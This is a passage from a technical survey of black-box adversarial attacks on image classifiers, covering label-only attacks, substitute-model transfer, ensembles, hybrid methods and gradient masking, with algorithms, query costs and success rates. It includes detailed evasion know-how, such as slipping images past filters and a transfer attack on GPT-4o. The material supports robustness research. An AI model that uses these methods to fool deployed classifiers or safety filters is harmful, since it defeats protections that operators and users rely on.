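| Network | Boundary Attack | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the label-only Boundary Attack's apparent win over Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack to running the white-box attack with a single constant c, although Brendel and colleagues say they used its default settings. When Cheng and colleagues searched for the best c for each image, the white-box attack won on all three datasets. On ImageNet its average distance was 1.94, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after 261,000 queries.

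The Boundary Attack's main drawback is the number of queries it needs. On ResNet-50 it took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes and DeepFool took 44 passes in total. But an attacker can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

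Brendel and colleagues also used only the top label to attack two commercial Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities. These were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few perturbations were as small as those for ImageNet, but most changed each value by roughly 8 to 25 levels out of 255, which left slightly noticeable noise in some images.

| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
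|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Black-box, decision-based | L2, minimum-norm | Untargeted or targeted | One image, its label and a misclassified starting image; for a targeted attack, an image of the target class | About 1.2 million queries to converge on ResNet-50 |

### HopSkipJumpAttack

The Boundary Attack throws away every failed step, although a failure also shows on which side of the boundary a point lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Each iteration has three parts:

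1. **Find the boundary.** Run a binary search between the current misclassified image and the original, and keep the closest misclassified point.
2. **Estimate the direction.** Query B points at a small distance from that point in random directions u_b. Let φ_b be 1 if the model misclassifies the point and −1 if not, and let φ̄ be the average. The estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b$$

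3. **Step.** Move along the estimate, away from the boundary. The first step size tried is the distance to the original divided by √t, where t is the number of the iteration. Halve it until the model misclassifies the new image.

Subtracting φ̄ makes the estimate less noisy. The binary search stops slightly on the misclassified side, so the outcomes are not evenly balanced.

A label gives less information than a score. In the previous section, the slopes 7 and −1 along (1, 1) and (1, −1) were enough to recover the gradient (3, 4) exactly. With labels alone, the attacker learns only that a step from the boundary along the first direction restores the correct label and a step along the second keeps the wrong one. Averaging the two directions with the first reversed, and without the correction for φ̄, gives (0, −1), which is 37 degrees away from the best direction, (−0.6, −0.8). More random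 directions reduce the error, so the attack uses 100√t of them in iteration t.

Stepping away from the boundary lets the next binary search reach it at a point closer to the original input. Suppose the attack on the linear classifier has reached the boundary at δ = (−0.333, 0) and the attacker knows the direction exactly. A step of 0.333 leads to (−0.533, −0.267), and the search back towards the original stops at (−0.2, −0.1), which reduces the distance from 0.333 to 0.224. A second iteration lowers it to 0.208, close to the minimum of 0.2.

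The attack uses most of its queries to estimate the direction. On a 224 × 224 colour image, each binary search in the L2 version takes 26 halvings, and 5,000 queries are enough for only about 16 iterations. The L∞ version steps along the signs of the estimated direction and replaces the straight-line search with clipping.

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues started untargeted attacks by blending more and more noise into the original image until the label changed, and started targeted attacks from a test image of the target class. Their description of the algorithm swaps these starting points. With 50,000 queries, the attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST network to 87.6% at ε = 0.3, close to the best white-box results of the time.

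| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Black-box, decision-based | L2 or L∞, minimum-norm | Untargeted or targeted | One image, its label and a misclassified starting image; for a targeted attack, an image of the target class | At least 100 queries per iteration; about 1,000 to 20,000 in total for untargeted attacks on ImageNet |

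### OPT and Sign-OPT: searching over directions

The OPT attack, from Cheng and colleagues' 2018 paper, turns the label into a number that does change gradually. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original to the nearest misclassified point in that direction:

$$g(\theta)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0:\ C\Big(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\Big)\neq y\Big\}$$

For a targeted attack, the label must equal t. In the linear example, g is 1/3 along (−1, 0), 1/4 along (0, −1) and 1/5 along (−0.6, −0.8). A small change in direction usually changes g only slightly, so the attacker can estimate the slope of g by finite differences, as score-based attacks do with confidence scores. OPT tries 20 random changes of direction per step and averages the results.

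However, every value of g requires its own binary search. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of these searches by checking only whether the boundary is closer in a new direction. The attacker queries the point in the new direction at the old distance. If the model misclassifies it, the boundary in that direction is closer. In the linear example, the boundary along (−1, 0) is 0.333 away. At the same distance along (−1, −0.1), the score has fallen by 1.13, enough to cross the boundary, so a single query shows that the new direction is better.

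Sign-OPT tests 200 random changes of direction this way. It adds together the changes that increased g, subtracts those that reduced it, and moves θ in the opposite direction to the total. It needs a precise value of g only for the updated direction and for choosing the step size.

OPT also works on models without gradients. Cheng and colleagues attacked a boosted-decision-tree MNIST classifier with 98.1% accuracy. The average L2 distance was 0.61 after about 5,100 queries, compared with 1.01 on a neural network after 126,000 queries.

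| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Black-box, decision-based | L2, with an L∞ version; minimum-norm | Untargeted or targeted | One image, its label and a direction that leads to misclassification; for a targeted attack, images of the target class | At least 20 boundary searches per step; averages of about 71,000 to 237,000 queries in the main ImageNet tests, depending on when the attack stopped |
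| Sign-OPT | Black-box, decision-based | L2, with an L∞ version; minimum-norm | Untargeted or targeted | The same | 200 queries per step plus a few boundary searches; about 30,000 queries for an average L2 of 3 on ImageNet |

### Distortion at equal query counts

These attacks start with a perturbation that already fools the classifier and keep shrinking it, so the fairest comparison is the distance from the original input after the same number of queries. The table gives L2 distances for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The first six rows are medians from the HopSkipJumpAttack paper, and the last three are averages from the Sign-OPT paper.

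| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJumpAttack | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.9 | 33.6 | 9.8 | not given |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 32.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | not given |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.84 | not given |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 72.0 | not given |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 82.9 | 71.8 | 38.8 | not given |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.9 | 53.8 | 11.0 | not given |
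| Untargeted | 4,000 | 210 | 83.9 | not given | 23.2 |
| Untargeted | 30,000 | 17.4 | 16.8 | not given | 2.99 |
| Untargeted | 160,000 | 4.6 | 4.3 | not given | 1.21 |

The two papers give very different figures for the Boundary Attack, 2.7 after 20,000 queries and 17.4 after 30,000. The difference may be partly because a few hard images can raise an average without affecting the median. Cheng and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found them about equally efficient. HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended slightly closer to the original image.

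Targeted attacks are much harder. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's median perturbation was 11.0, while Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack averaged 0.96 for random targets on a different ImageNet network. Chen and colleagues suggest that starting from an arbitrary image can trap the search in a poor local minimum.

Sign-OPT's apparent advantage over the white-box attack on CIFAR-10 probably came from a poorly tuned run of the white-box attack. Sign-OPT reached an average perturbation of 0.13 after 12,000 queries, compared with 0.25 for the white-box attack, but the OPT paper measured 0.10 for the same white-box attack on a network of the same design and accuracy.

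### RayS: directions for L∞

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, adapt the search over directions to L∞. As with FGSM, the best L∞ perturbations tend to move every pixel by the same amount, so RayS considers only directions whose entries are all 1 or −1. The problem becomes choosing a sign for each input value:

1. Start with the same sign everywhere, and find the distance at which the label changes.
2. Flip the signs in one block of the image and query the new direction at the best distance so far.
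3. If the label is correct, discard the flip. If it is wrong, keep the flip and run a binary search for the new, shorter distance.
4. After trying every block, cut the image into twice as many blocks and continue.

RayS needs only one query to reject a bad flip. Suppose it has found the direction (1, −1) in the linear example, where the boundary is at a distance of 1 in L∞. Flipping the first sign gives (−1, −1), and the binary search finds the boundary at 1/7, the true minimum. Flipping the second sign then restores the correct label at that distance, so RayS rejects the flip. The attacker needs no misclassified image to start from and has no step sizes to tune.

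Chen and Gu gave each attack up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows success rates, with RayS's average number of queries in brackets.

| Network and limit | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 31.0% | 60.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% (793) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 0.05 | 14.2% | 36.0% | 19.9% | 99.8% (574) |
| ImageNet, Inception v3, 0.05 | 21.9% | 39.9% | 23.7% | 98.9% (748) |

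The table's ImageNet success rate for HopSkipJumpAttack looks too low. The HopSkipJumpAttack paper reports a median L∞ distance of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of those attacks were within 0.05. This doesn't affect RayS's high success rate, but RayS's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack may be much smaller than the table shows.

An attacker needs more queries without access to the scores. At the same limit, Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 and 197 on Inception v3. RayS, which uses only labels, needed about eight times as many on ResNet-50 and four times as many on Inception v3.

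| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | Black-box, decision-based | L∞, minimum-norm | Untargeted | One image and its label | One query per rejected flip; averages of 574 to 748 queries on ImageNet at ε = 0.05 |

### Bayesian optimization and the 1,000-query claim

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that starts from the original image and searches for any misclassification within a fixed perturbation limit. It chooses each query using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. Every failed query returns the same value, so the results don't show which failure came closest. The statistical model still steers new queries towards untested perturbations because it records which ones have been tried.

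This method works poorly with many variables, so the attack searches only coarse patterns. Under L∞ it chooses one value per block and colour channel on a grid of at most 18 × 18, or at most 972 variables. Under L2 it combines low-frequency waves. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with 1,000 queries.

| Norm and limit | Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
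| L∞, 0.05 | Sign-OPT | 10.3% | 7.5% | 15.9% |
| L∞, 0.05 | Bayesian optimization | 67.5% | 44.3% | 78.5% |
| L2, 5 | Sign-OPT | 13.7% | 7.1% | 19.8% |
| L2, 5 | Bayesian optimization | 20.1% | 11.4% | 24.0% |
| L2, 20 | Sign-OPT | 43.5% | 22.8% | 60.6% |
| L2, 20 | Bayesian optimization | 66.7% | 39.9% | 72.0% |

Successful L∞ attacks averaged 34 to 72 queries, so most of the 1,000 allowed queries added little. Much of the success came from the coarse wave patterns. On ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 20, replacing them with random vectors halved the success rate to 33.3%.

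According to NIST's taxonomy, which cites Shukla and colleagues' work on Bayesian optimization, recent black-box techniques can evade classifiers with "typically less than 1000" queries. Those experiments capped each attack at 1,000 queries, and at least three quarters of the attacks failed at an L2 distance of 5. The figure is reasonable for untargeted attacks with a generous L∞ limit, where RayS also averages under 1,000 queries. It is far too optimistic for targeted attacks on ImageNet, where HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance was still 72 after 1,000 queries.

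| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-based Bayesian optimization | Black-box, decision-based | L∞ or L2, fixed budget | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | Up to 1,000 queries; averages of 34 to 110 for untargeted successes on ImageNet |

### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

The attacks from 2019 are still standard baselines. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) compares its method with HopSkipJumpAttack, Sign-OPT and GeoDA, which treats the boundary as locally flat. The paper names AdvViT and PAR as the strongest label-only attacks designed for transformers.

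Newer methods mostly refine one of the two approaches above. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) singles out TtBA as especially efficient among methods that estimate the perpendicular to the boundary. TtBA combines the current perturbation with the estimated perpendicular and checks the boundary's curvature to avoid getting stuck. CGBA searches along a semicircle, which is certain to meet the boundary however curved it is. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moves the search from pixels into a latent space, a compressed representation of images, to avoid the visible noise that pixel-wise attacks leave.

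*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) introduces ARS-OPT, an attack in the OPT family that speeds up the search over directions. PARS-OPT, a version of ARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute models. The paper reports that the two outperform 13 earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a model based on CLIP, which links images and text.

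*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) questions whether all queries should count equally. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter, for example, may lose their account if too many attempts are flagged. HopSkipJumpAttack is poorly suited to this setting because about half of its queries around a boundary point are flagged. An earlier stealthy version of the attack therefore replaced its direction estimate with OPT's, whereas *Rewriting the Budget* adapts untargeted attacks to treat flagged queries as worse than unflagged ones.

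## How can an attacker use a substitute model?

Attacks that use a substitute model rely on *transferability*, the tendency of an adversarial example computed for one model to fool another. They need few or no queries to the target model. They work well when the attack is untargeted and the perturbation is fairly large, but are much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong class.

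### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. They computed L-BFGS perturbations for each network and tested them on all three. They then enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1. The table gives the resulting error rates.

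| Perturbation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed for B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Computed for C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Computed for A, enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Computed for B, enlarged | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Computed for C, enlarged | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The original perturbations transferred poorly because L-BFGS moves an image just across the decision boundary of the network being attacked, so the attack fails on any network whose boundary lies slightly further away. Once enlarged, A's perturbations fooled C on 43% of images, although the two networks had no training images in common. C's enlarged perturbations caused more errors on B than on A, even though A has the same design as C.

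An attacker who relies on transfer should therefore use the whole perturbation budget instead of stopping as soon as the attack succeeds on the substitute. Raising the margin κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack serves the same purpose.

### Training a substitute on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build a substitute without a large labeled dataset. The attacker collects a few inputs and has the target label them:

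1. Collect a small seed set, for example ten handwritten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of every new image in the set.
3. Train the substitute F on the labeled images.
4. For each image x with label y, create a new one by moving every pixel by λ in the direction that raises the substitute's output for y:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F(x)_y\big)$$

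5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2. After a few rounds, attack the substitute and submit the results to the target.

The gradient in step 4 is one row of the substitute's Jacobian, the table of derivatives that JSMA also uses. Papernot and colleagues chose this direction because the model's output varies quickly along it, so labels there should reveal more about the target's decision boundaries. Substitutes trained by querying the target with images of random noise failed to learn.

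The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. Against the researchers' own traffic-sign classifier, adversarial examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from substitutes with 71%. The substitute's design had a larger effect at moderate perturbation sizes than the paper's phrase "limited impact" suggests. In a test of nine designs on MNIST at ε = 0.4, transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%. A copy of the target's design had the highest rate, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop.

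#### The three commercial services

Researchers uploaded MNIST to services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which trained classifiers automatically and did not disclose the parameters. They then attacked each classifier with FGSM examples computed at ε = 0.3 on a substitute model.

MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples when the seed set was 150 MNIST test images, and 78.72% when it was 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The set doubles every round, so after six rounds the 100 drawn digits had grown to 6,400 labeled images, while the 150 test images would have grown to 9,600. The often-quoted pairing of 84.24% with 6,400 queries therefore appears to mix two experiments.

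For Amazon and Google, the table shows the misclassification rate by number of queries.

| Service | Substitute | 800 queries | 2,000 queries, refined method | 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Neural network | 87.44% | 95.68% | 96.78% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 95.83% | 96.43% |
| Google | Neural network | 84.50% | 91.57% | 97.17% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 88.94% | 97.72% | 92.05% |

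The refined method reverses the sign of λ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range. After the first three rounds, it also generates new images from only 400 randomly chosen images per round instead of the whole set. With 100 seed images, this reduces the number of queries over ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

These were easy targets in some respects. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was multinomial logistic regression, a linear classifier, and FGSM works well against linear classifiers. The rates also include images that the models misclassified without an attack, about 8% for Amazon and Google. The experiments give little indication of how many queries an attack on a large photograph classifier would need. Even for 32 × 32-pixel traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues started with 500 or 1,000 images, and doubling 1,000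 six times gives 64,000.

#### Scores or labels?

*SoK* (2023), a survey that also divides attackers by the quality and quantity of their data, correctly classifies the attack as label-only, whereas NIST's taxonomy describes its queries as score-based. The paper describing the attack defines the attacker's only capability as seeing the label for a chosen input. MetaMind's interface returned only a label. Amazon's also returned probabilities, but the researchers discarded them and kept the most likely label.

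HopSkipJumpAttack and RayS, described in the previous section, need hundreds or thousands of queries for every image. An attacker with a substitute model uses queries to train the substitute once, and can then craft adversarial examples for any number of images without further queries. However, the attacker doesn't know whether a particular example fools the target until they submit it.

| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
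|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute training | Black-box, decision-based | That of the attack run on the substitute; L∞ in the main tests | Untargeted in the tests | A small seed set; 100 to 150 images for MNIST | 800 to 6,400 queries in the Amazon and Google tests, plus training; then none per image |

### Transfer without queries

For a pure transfer attack, the attacker has to get a substitute without querying the target, either by using a pretrained model for the same task or by training one on similar data. This is easy on ImageNet, because anyone can download dozens of classifiers trained on the same images as the target. An attacker facing a private model with unusual classes may have no comparable model or data.

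Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived what makes such an attack succeed. Let h be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input and ĥ the gradient of the substitute's. Under an L2 limit, the best linear step on the substitute has length ε and follows ĥ. It raises the target's loss by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h}{\|\hat h\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|h\|_2\cos\theta$$

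where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack has θ = 0, so the cosine is the fraction of its effect that survives the transfer.

For example, suppose the target is the linear classifier from the first section, with weights (3, 4) and a boundary 0.2 from the input. A substitute with weights (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with the target. A step of 0.2 along the substitute's weights lowers the target's score by 0.96, just short of the 1 needed to reach the boundary, but a step of 0.21 succeeds. If the substitute used only the first feature, the cosine would be 0.6 and the attacker would need a step of about 0.33.

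Demontis and colleagues identify three factors:

- **The size of the target's gradient, ‖h‖.** This depends only on the target. Strongly regularized models, whose training penalizes complexity, tend to have smaller gradients and resist attacks better than weakly regularized models of the same type.
- **The alignment of the gradients, cos θ.** This depends on both models. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can't measure it directly.
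- **The variability of the substitute's loss.** If retraining the substitute on a different sample of data would change its loss a great deal, the attacker may be climbing a peak that exists only in that one model.

The last two factors favour simple substitutes. In one experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to tell 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for the target and the substitute. Attacks built on strongly regularized substitutes transferred better on average than those built on weakly regularized ones of the same type. They worked about as well with a fifth of the data and without any labels from the target. These were small two-class models, though, so the advice to prefer simple substitutes may not fully apply to ImageNet classifiers.

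Adversarial examples made on a substitute can also fool models that have no gradient, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Random forests were easy to fool under an L2 limit. For example, one tree checked whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On Android malware, where an L1 limit allowed only a few changed features, random forests were much more robust because the attack rarely changed a feature in every tree.

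Zheng and colleagues tested how well architectural similarity between substitute and target predicts transfer, using 144 pairs of ImageNet models from four families. Adversarial examples transferred well within a family, but similarity predicted transfer poorly between families. For instance, they transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. A better predictor was how closely the perturbations that fool one model resemble those that fool the other, which again is hard to know in advance.

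### Making examples transfer better

An attack that works better in the white-box setting can transfer less well to other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same setting, with an L∞ limit of 16/255. The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet images that each model misclassified when the substitute was a ResNet-50.

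| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
| BFA, a feature-level loss | 98.4% | 94.1% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| MEF, a search for flat regions | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
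| OPS, many input changes | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

The basic iterative method fools the substitute twice as often as FGSM does, but its perturbations transfer less well to other models. Its repeated steps fit the perturbation to details of the substitute, a ResNet-50, that other models lack, much as a model can overfit its training data. Most improvements to the method are designed to prevent this overfitting.

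**Momentum** keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{k+1}=\mu\,g_k+\frac{\nabla_x\mathrm{loss}}{\|\nabla_x\mathrm{loss}\|_1},\qquad x_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})\big)$$

Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient is 0.4, then −0.3, then 0.4. Without momentum, the pixel moves up, down and up again, but with μ = 1 the running totals are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so it moves up each time. Directions that persist over several steps are less likely to be specific to one model. But Zheng and colleagues found that momentum attacks transfer less well if they run for too many steps, because the gradients accumulate too much.

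With **input changes**, the attacker resizes, shifts, rotates or shuffles parts of the image before computing the gradient, and often averages the gradients from several altered copies. This favors perturbations that work even when the image isn't aligned exactly with the substitute's filters. Changing separate parts of the image in different ways usually works better than changing the whole image at once.

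**Feature-level losses** target the substitute's middle layers instead of its output, because those layers detect features that other networks also tend to use, while the final layers are more specific to one model. FIA, an early attack of this kind, fooled the ViT on only 12.6% of images, slightly less than momentum alone. BFA, which suppresses features specific to the substitute and strengthens those likely to be shared, fooled it on 52.7%.

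MEF searches for inputs around which the substitute's loss stays high over a whole neighbourhood. If the target's loss is a slightly shifted version of the substitute's, an input on a broad plateau is more likely to keep a high loss on the target than one on a sharp peak.

The attacker can also change the substitute itself. One attack in the benchmark, DRA, fine-tunes the substitute so that its gradients match the data distribution more closely. DRA had the best result against the adversarially trained model, 70.8%.

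The benchmark in the last column of the table counts every wrong answer as a success, including on images that the model would have misclassified anyway. Even the weakest attack scores 39.7% there, so most of that figure is probably ordinary error. The benchmark also uses a limit of 16/255, twice the one commonly used to test defences.

Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones that the newer attacks' developers had left out of their comparisons. They also note that many recent attacks succeed by computing more gradients per step, and they ask researchers to report this extra computation. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) follows one of the benchmark's recommendations by testing against both convolutional networks and transformers. It introduces another way to change the input and compares the resulting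 attack with six existing transfer attacks.

### Attacking several substitutes at once

An *ensemble* attack looks for one perturbation that fools several substitutes, usually by averaging their losses or logits. In the linear example, if two substitutes have weights (5, 2) and (1, 6), their cosines with the target's weights (3, 4) are 0.85 and 0.89. The average of the two weight vectors is exactly (3, 4), because their errors cancel. Real models' errors cancel only partly, but the gain is still large. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a momentum attack fooled the ViT on 32.2% of images when it used four convolutional networks as substitutes, compared with 14.5% when it used only the ResNet-50.

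Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of substitutes to 64. Their attacks were targeted, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, and the success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of substitutes T:

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

Going from 32 substitutes to 64 therefore helps about as much as going from one to two, but takes 32 more models. (The formula can only hold over a limited range, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.)

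Liu and colleagues found that the standard momentum attack stops making progress on large ensembles because the gradients of ordinary models point in such different directions that their average shrinks towards zero. They instead used an optimizer that favours directions on which the models agree.

Large ensembles also raised the success rate against defences, by more than 20% for adversarially trained models and by more than 30% for DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model before they are classified. With an ensemble of CLIP image encoders, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4o, a commercial model that OpenAI has since replaced. This is good evidence that transfer attacks can work against a model whose architecture and parameters are unpublished.

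*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes an attack that reduces the time and memory a large ensemble needs by using only some of its substitutes at each step. With two of four active at a time, average success was 44.4%, compared with 45.2% for all four. The time fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.1 and the memory from 18.4 GB to 11.2 GB.

### Why targeted transfer is harder

An untargeted attack only has to disrupt the features that the target model relies on, and any wrong class will do. A targeted attack has to produce the features of one chosen class, which the target model may represent differently from the substitute. An untargeted attacker has little control over which label the target model assigns. In the attack on MetaMind, as ε grew, the network labeled most of the altered digits 4 or 8, whatever the original digit was.

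Wang and colleagues ran several attacks in both forms. The targeted versions had 300 steps instead of 10.

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR, shuffled and rotated blocks | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| DeCoWA, local warping | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| L2T, learned combinations of changes | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |

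L2T narrows the gap on ordinary models. But against the adversarially trained model, every targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images. OPS succeeded on 45.2%, more than twice its rate on the undefended VGG-16. Wang and colleagues don't explain this result, which conflicts with their statement that all the targeted input-change attacks do poorly against defences.

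| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from one substitute | Black-box, no queries | That of the attack run on the substitute; usually L∞ with a fixed budget | Untargeted; targeted with much lower success | One image, its label or a target class, and a pretrained model or similar data | 10 steps (untargeted) or 300 (targeted) in the 2026 benchmark, often with several gradients per step |
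| Ensemble transfer | Black-box, no queries | The same | The same, with higher success | The same, with several models | One gradient per active substitute per step, sometimes more |

### Combining a substitute with queries

Hybrid attacks use the substitute model to find directions in which to perturb the input, then correct them by querying the target. With transfer alone, the attacker gets no feedback from the target. An attacker who relies only on queries starts without knowing which direction to try.

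An attacker can use a substitute model to improve the gradient estimate. The NES estimates described earlier, from 50 randomly perturbed copies of a large image, had a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. A substitute's gradient with a cosine of 0.1 would be ten times better aligned, and the attacker can measure the target's slope along it with two queries. Attacks such as PRGF combine the substitute's gradient with random directions, so they can still make progress when that gradient is misleading.

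*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) searches over the weights of an ensemble instead of over pixels. The attacker computes an adversarial example on about 20 substitutes, submits it, and uses the target's response to adjust each substitute's weight before computing the next example. The search has about 20 variables instead of hundreds of thousands, and nearly every candidate is already a plausible adversarial example. The paper reports that targeted attacks succeeded after three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods needed. The method requires substitutes that resemble the target, while Square Attack and other pure query attacks need no substitutes.

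Hybrid attacks performed best in both groups of query attacks in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. MCG was the best score-based attack, with PRGF close behind, and CISA was the best decision-based attack. The score-based hybrids also kept high success rates at very small perturbation limits. An attacker who can query the target and find a reasonable substitute has little reason to use only queries or only the substitute.

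| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate ensemble search | Black-box, score-based, with substitutes | L2 or L∞, fixed budget | Untargeted or targeted | One image, its label or a target class, and about 20 pretrained models | About 3 queries on average for targeted attacks, plus a white-box attack on the ensemble for each |
| PRGF and MCG | Black-box, score-based, with a substitute | L2 or L∞, fixed budget | Untargeted or targeted | One image, its label or a target class, and a pretrained model | Fewer queries than score-based attacks without a substitute |
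| CISA | Black-box, decision-based, with a substitute | L2 or L∞ | Untargeted or targeted | One image, its label or a target class, a misclassified starting image and a pretrained model | The fewest queries of the decision-based attacks in the benchmark |

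## Why do gradient attacks sometimes fail on models that are not robust?

A gradient attack fails on a vulnerable model when the gradient doesn't lead towards nearby adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a white-box attack weaker than a black-box attack that uses only scores, labels or a substitute model. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and run a black-box attack, but an evaluator who tries only gradient attacks may report a robust accuracy that is far too high.

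Suppose a defender takes the linear classifier from the first section and rounds its score to two decimals. The rounded score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is 0 and PGD has no direction to follow. A score-based attacker who moves the first feature up and down by 0.1 still gets scores of 1.3 and 0.7, and can divide their difference by 0.2 to get the correct weight, 3. Rounding moves the decision boundary by only 0.001, so a decision-based attack works as before. A transfer attack also works if the attacker computes it on the same classifier without the rounding. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to show that gradient attacks are not always stronger than black-box ones.

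### Broken, random and vanishing gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified three ways a defence's design can mask gradients.

Broken gradients (the paper calls them "shattered") come from operations without a useful derivative or from numerical errors, as in defensive distillation. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.68, so the derivative is 0. To get around this, evaluators run the defended model normally in the forward pass, but replace the troublesome part with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the defence is a filter g that changes the image only slightly, they can treat it as no filter at all:

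$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This technique is called *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

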